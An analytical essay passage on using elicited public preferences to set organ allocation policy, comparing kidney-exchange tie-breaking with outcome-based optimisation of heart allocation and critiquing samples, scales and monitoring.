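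### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients who are incompatible with their willing donors swap donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020) used elicited preferences to choose between sets of swaps that give the same number of transplants. They asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and general health. Using their answers, the researchers estimated a weight for each type of patient.

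Suppose pair 1 can swap with pair 2 or pair 3, but not both. Either swap gives two transplants, so the program picks the one whose patients have the higher total weight. If a fourth pair joins that can swap only with pair 3, then swapping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives four transplants, so the program must choose those swaps, even if patient 4 has the lowest weight.

Breaking ties is the safest way to use weights that an agency doesn't fully trust, because an error in them can never reduce the number of transplants in a round. But in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, patients of the less favoured types were less likely to get a kidney than they would have been without the weights. Changing the weights made little difference unless it changed the order of the patients, so a type that people only slightly prefer may win nearly every tie.

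The rule also contains the value judgement that the number of transplants comes first, and the weights can't change this because they are only used to break ties. Some people might accept one fewer transplant to save a patient who has almost no other chance of a match.

### Optimising for outcomes

Zilberstein and colleagues, who are computer scientists and heart surgeons, take the third approach. They ask people what the whole heart transplant system should achieve, then have a program find a policy that achieves it. Each question shows two sets of results for the country, and the respondent picks one or says they are too close to call. The results cover six outcomes:

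1. the average years of life that each donor heart adds, compared with the patient staying on the waiting list;
2. the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year after joining the list;
3. the share of patients who get a transplant within a year of joining;
4. the transplant rate among patients from economically distressed communities;
5. the transplant rate among patients who are biologically hard to match;
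6. the average distance a heart travels.

The program scales each outcome from 0 to 1 and models a person's utility as linear, *u*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. This is stricter than an additive model, because every extra year of life must be worth the same as the last, but it keeps the interview short. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the program assumed only that people prefer more of each good outcome, the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

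### Cutting, then sieving

As with minimax regret, the program starts with every possible set of weights, and each answer rules some out. With six outcomes, the possible weights form a five-dimensional region, and each answer cuts off part of it, which is why this is called a *cutting-plane* method. The program places each cut through a central point of the region so that either answer removes a good part of it.

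The cuts work well at first but can stall before the weights are precise, so after 30 questions the program switches to *sieving*. In every result it now shows, the squares of the numbers add up to 1, as 0.8² + 0.6² does, so more of one outcome always means less of another. Among all such results, a person with linear utility prefers the one whose numbers are in proportion to her weights. The program can therefore work out her weights by finding her favourite. For example, if there are two outcomes and her weights are 0.75 and 0.25, her favourite is about (0.95, 0.32).

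The program covers the possibilities with millions of candidate results and deletes those that her earlier answers already rule out as her favourite. It then draws a small random sample, asks her enough questions to put the sample in order, and uses that order to work out which other candidates must be worse than the best in the sample. On average, each round removes at least half of those left. For *d* outcomes and a permitted error of *ε*, the expected number of sieving questions grows no faster than

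*d*² log²(1/*ε*) log(*d* log(1/*ε*))

This guarantee assumes that she never makes a mistake. In simulations with six outcomes, the combined method needed fewer questions than cutting alone, sieving alone or a version of minimax regret. It needed about as many questions as the best earlier method but had 30 percent less error when the simulated answers were noisy.

Heart policies will change as medicine does, and Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights that an agency could reuse. Minimax regret would be a natural choice if the agency had a fixed list of policies, but a small regret over one list is little evidence of a small regret over the next.

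### What 26 people said

The researchers sent the survey to members of academic communities, and 26 people completed it. Each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. To test the program's estimate of their weights, each person then answered ten more random questions that it had not used.

The estimated weights predicted 75.8 percent of the test answers, or 80.0 percent excluding answers of "too close to call". The paper also reports 91.2 percent when errors of up to 0.1 in utility count as correct. That allowance is large, since at the group's average weights 0.1 is worth about 4.6 years of life per donor heart, or 18 percentage points of survival on the waiting list. The model predicts big differences well, which is useful, but closely competing policies may differ by far less than 0.1.

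Thirteen respondents had also explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the respondents' earlier answers to three language models to test whether the models would pick up preferences that a linear formula can't express, such as a minimum acceptable survival rate. For these 13 people, the linear model got 82.3 percent of the test questions right. The language models got 64.6 to 73.1 percent right alone, and 72.3 to 79.2 percent when also given the person's linear weights. Using a language model only for close questions gave 74.6 to 77.7 percent.

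On the 130 test questions, the gap between the linear model and the best language model is four answers. So the experiment gives no reason to replace the linear model, but it doesn't show that people's preferences are linear. At least two of the language models were small, and a larger one might have used the explanations better. A simple baseline, such as the group's average weights, would also have been informative.

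### The policy that came out

The researchers averaged everyone's weights and used the result as the goal for allocating hearts. A program first used real data from January to March 2019 to work out who should have received each heart, given all the donors and patients who would arrive. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without data on future arrivals. They tested the network in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019.

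The table compares it with current practice, which sorts patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood match and distance, and with a *greedy* policy, which gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years. The last column shows the best result a program with perfect foresight could achieve.

| Outcome (range used in the questions) | Average weight | Current practice | Greedy | Optimised | Perfect foresight |
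|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart (5–22) | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list (50–100%) | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year (40–100%) | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities (20–80%) | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match (20–80%) | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
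| Miles travelled (0–1,000) | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of best possible utility | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The main result, in the bottom row, is that the optimised policy reaches 0.95 of the best possible utility and current practice reaches 0.66. But these ratios depend on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. Survival on the waiting list adds about 0.21 to every policy's score, although the policies barely differ on it. If the survival scale started at 87 percent instead of 50, with each percentage point worth the same as before, current practice would drop to 0.39 and the optimised policy to 0.90.

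A safer comparison is the share of the possible improvement over current practice that each policy achieves, because it doesn't depend on where zero is set. The optimised policy achieves 84 percent (0.133 out of 0.158), and the greedy policy achieves 77 percent without eliciting any preferences. About nine-tenths of the optimised policy's gain comes from adding years of life, and the greedy policy adds slightly more of them.

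The elicited weights therefore account for only a small part of the improvement over current practice, and what they improve is mostly fairness. Compared with the greedy policy, the optimised one raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from distressed communities and by 3.3 points for those who are hard to match, but each heart yields about a tenth of a year less life. Many people would probably accept that trade, but finding this out required asking them about fairness.

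The life years are predictions from a statistical model. The greedy policy picks the patients with the highest predictions, and the optimised policy also relies heavily on them. Both will therefore tend to pick patients whose benefit the model overestimates. The simulation counts the predicted years, which those patients may not live, so the true gain could be smaller than the simulated one.

### Whose weights, and how far hearts travel

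Of the 26 respondents, 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the Northeast of the United States. The published demographics don't show whether any had needed a transplant. Another 22 people, 46 percent of those who started the survey, quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them. People who found the questions confusing, or disliked trading deaths against miles, may have had different views from those who finished.

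The optimised policy does better than current practice on five outcomes and worse only on distance, so a person would prefer current practice only if they gave distance at least 2.7 times as much weight as life years. If the simulation is right, almost any sample would have favoured the optimised policy.

The sample matters much more for choosing a new policy. The weights for hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared about these patients far more than the rest did. A different 26 people could easily have produced a different average, and therefore a different policy.

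Distance deserves more attention than its weight of 0.04 suggests. Under the optimised policy, hearts travel 731 miles on average, 20 percent further than now. At the average weights, respondents would accept about 540 extra miles for one more year of life per heart, so the longer trips are consistent with their preferences. But a donor heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, and long trips make more work for staff. The lung board has just increased the weight on distance because it believes that complicated logistics lead staff to skip patients on the list. In the simulation, every heart goes to the patient the policy selects, so if staff skipped patients in practice, the system would not achieve the results in the table.

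### Single decisions or overall results

Zilberstein and colleagues object to asking people about single decisions, as both AHP exercises and Freedman and colleagues' study do. A person who says that blood type should count more than distance is partly guessing what will happen if it does. She can't know how many people will die on the waiting list as a result, but a simulation can estimate that. She can say how many extra miles a saved life is worth. On this view, asking her to choose how many points each factor gets confuses ends with means.

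The lung score supports this argument. Valapour et al. had to run simulations to find out how different weights would affect deaths, which nobody could have learned by comparing attributes in pairs. Asking about outcomes also leaves the agency free to change its methods. If a new preservation device let hearts travel for ten hours, the agency could rerun the optimisation with the same weights on the other five outcomes, but it would need a new round of questions to update points for distance.

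Asking about single decisions can reveal some concerns that never show up in totals. The lung score gives extra points to people who have donated an organ. They are so few that this priority hardly changes any national average, yet many would say the system owes them something. In interviews about kidneys, some members of the public wanted waiting time to count out of fairness to those who had waited longest. None of the six outcomes captures either claim. Two policies could score the same on all six even if one broke ties by waiting time and the other by which hospital had more influence, and respondents asked only about these outcomes would have no way to object.

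When possible swaps in a kidney exchange tie, they produce the same number of transplants, so the program only has to decide who gets them. People asked to choose between two patients are therefore stating a preference about the end itself rather than a means to it.

People may also understand such questions better. In the example screen from the heart survey, one option has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, 95 fewer transplants, 2,447 more years of life, and changes in three other outcomes. The same screen compares survival rates of 53.5 and 67.4 percent, but every policy in the simulation had a rate of about 87 percent. Respondents were therefore judging results far from any they were likely to get, and the program relied on the linear assumption to apply their answers to real policies.

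Outcome questions are better for setting the goal, because they separate what people want from predictions about how to achieve it. Questions about patients are better for setting limits on how the program may pursue that goal, such as which differences between patients may count. An agency can also use questions about patients to test the optimised policy, by showing people pairs of patients from the simulation and whom the policy chose, then asking whether they can accept the choices. If they often can't, the list of outcomes is probably incomplete.

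An agency that chooses outcomes as its goal can still score patients with points instead of using a neural network. It could simulate several sets of points, as Valapour et al. did, and adopt the set whose results have the highest utility. Those results might be somewhat worse than the network's, but a patient could add up her own score and see why someone else came first.

### What to record and when to ask again

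The agency should record who answered, who dropped out, the exact questions and the ranges they covered. It should record the formula's curves as well as its weights, since the lung example shows that a curve can matter more than a weight. If a board later changes the numbers, the record should show what the respondents said, what the board changed, and why. The 2026 lung weights, for example, came from a board resolution about logistics and do not measure what the public values.

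Before it starts, the agency should also write down the results it expects and the evidence behind each forecast. When the real results come in, it can tell what has gone wrong and redo only that part.

| What the agency sees | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Results differ from the forecast | Correct the predictions and rerun the optimisation with the same weights |
| Staff often override the program | Ask for their reasons, which may reveal a practical obstacle or a missing outcome |
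| Results fall outside the range in the questions | Ask again over the new range |
| A fresh sample gives different answers | Estimate the weights again |
| One group does much worse than expected | Check the predictions for that group, and whether anyone from it was asked |

Current practice for hearts is already a case of the third kind. It adds 4.53 years per heart, just below the range that respondents saw.

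The OPTN's plan for monitoring lung allocation is a reasonable model. It tracks deaths and transplants by age, blood type, height, region and diagnosis, and the share of lungs that staff place out of sequence, with monthly figures and a detailed report every three months. It also divides the years since 2021 into five periods, because the score has changed several times and staff behaviour may have changed when HRSA drew attention to skipping. It will still be difficult to tell how much of any change in deaths came from the new weights. An agency that can introduce new weights in some regions before others would learn more about their effect.

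A date for reconsidering the weights is harder to ignore than a promise to review them. The emergency change to the lung score expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. An agency could put the same condition on every set of elicited weights, so that they lapse unless someone checks them against the results and asks people about their preferences again.
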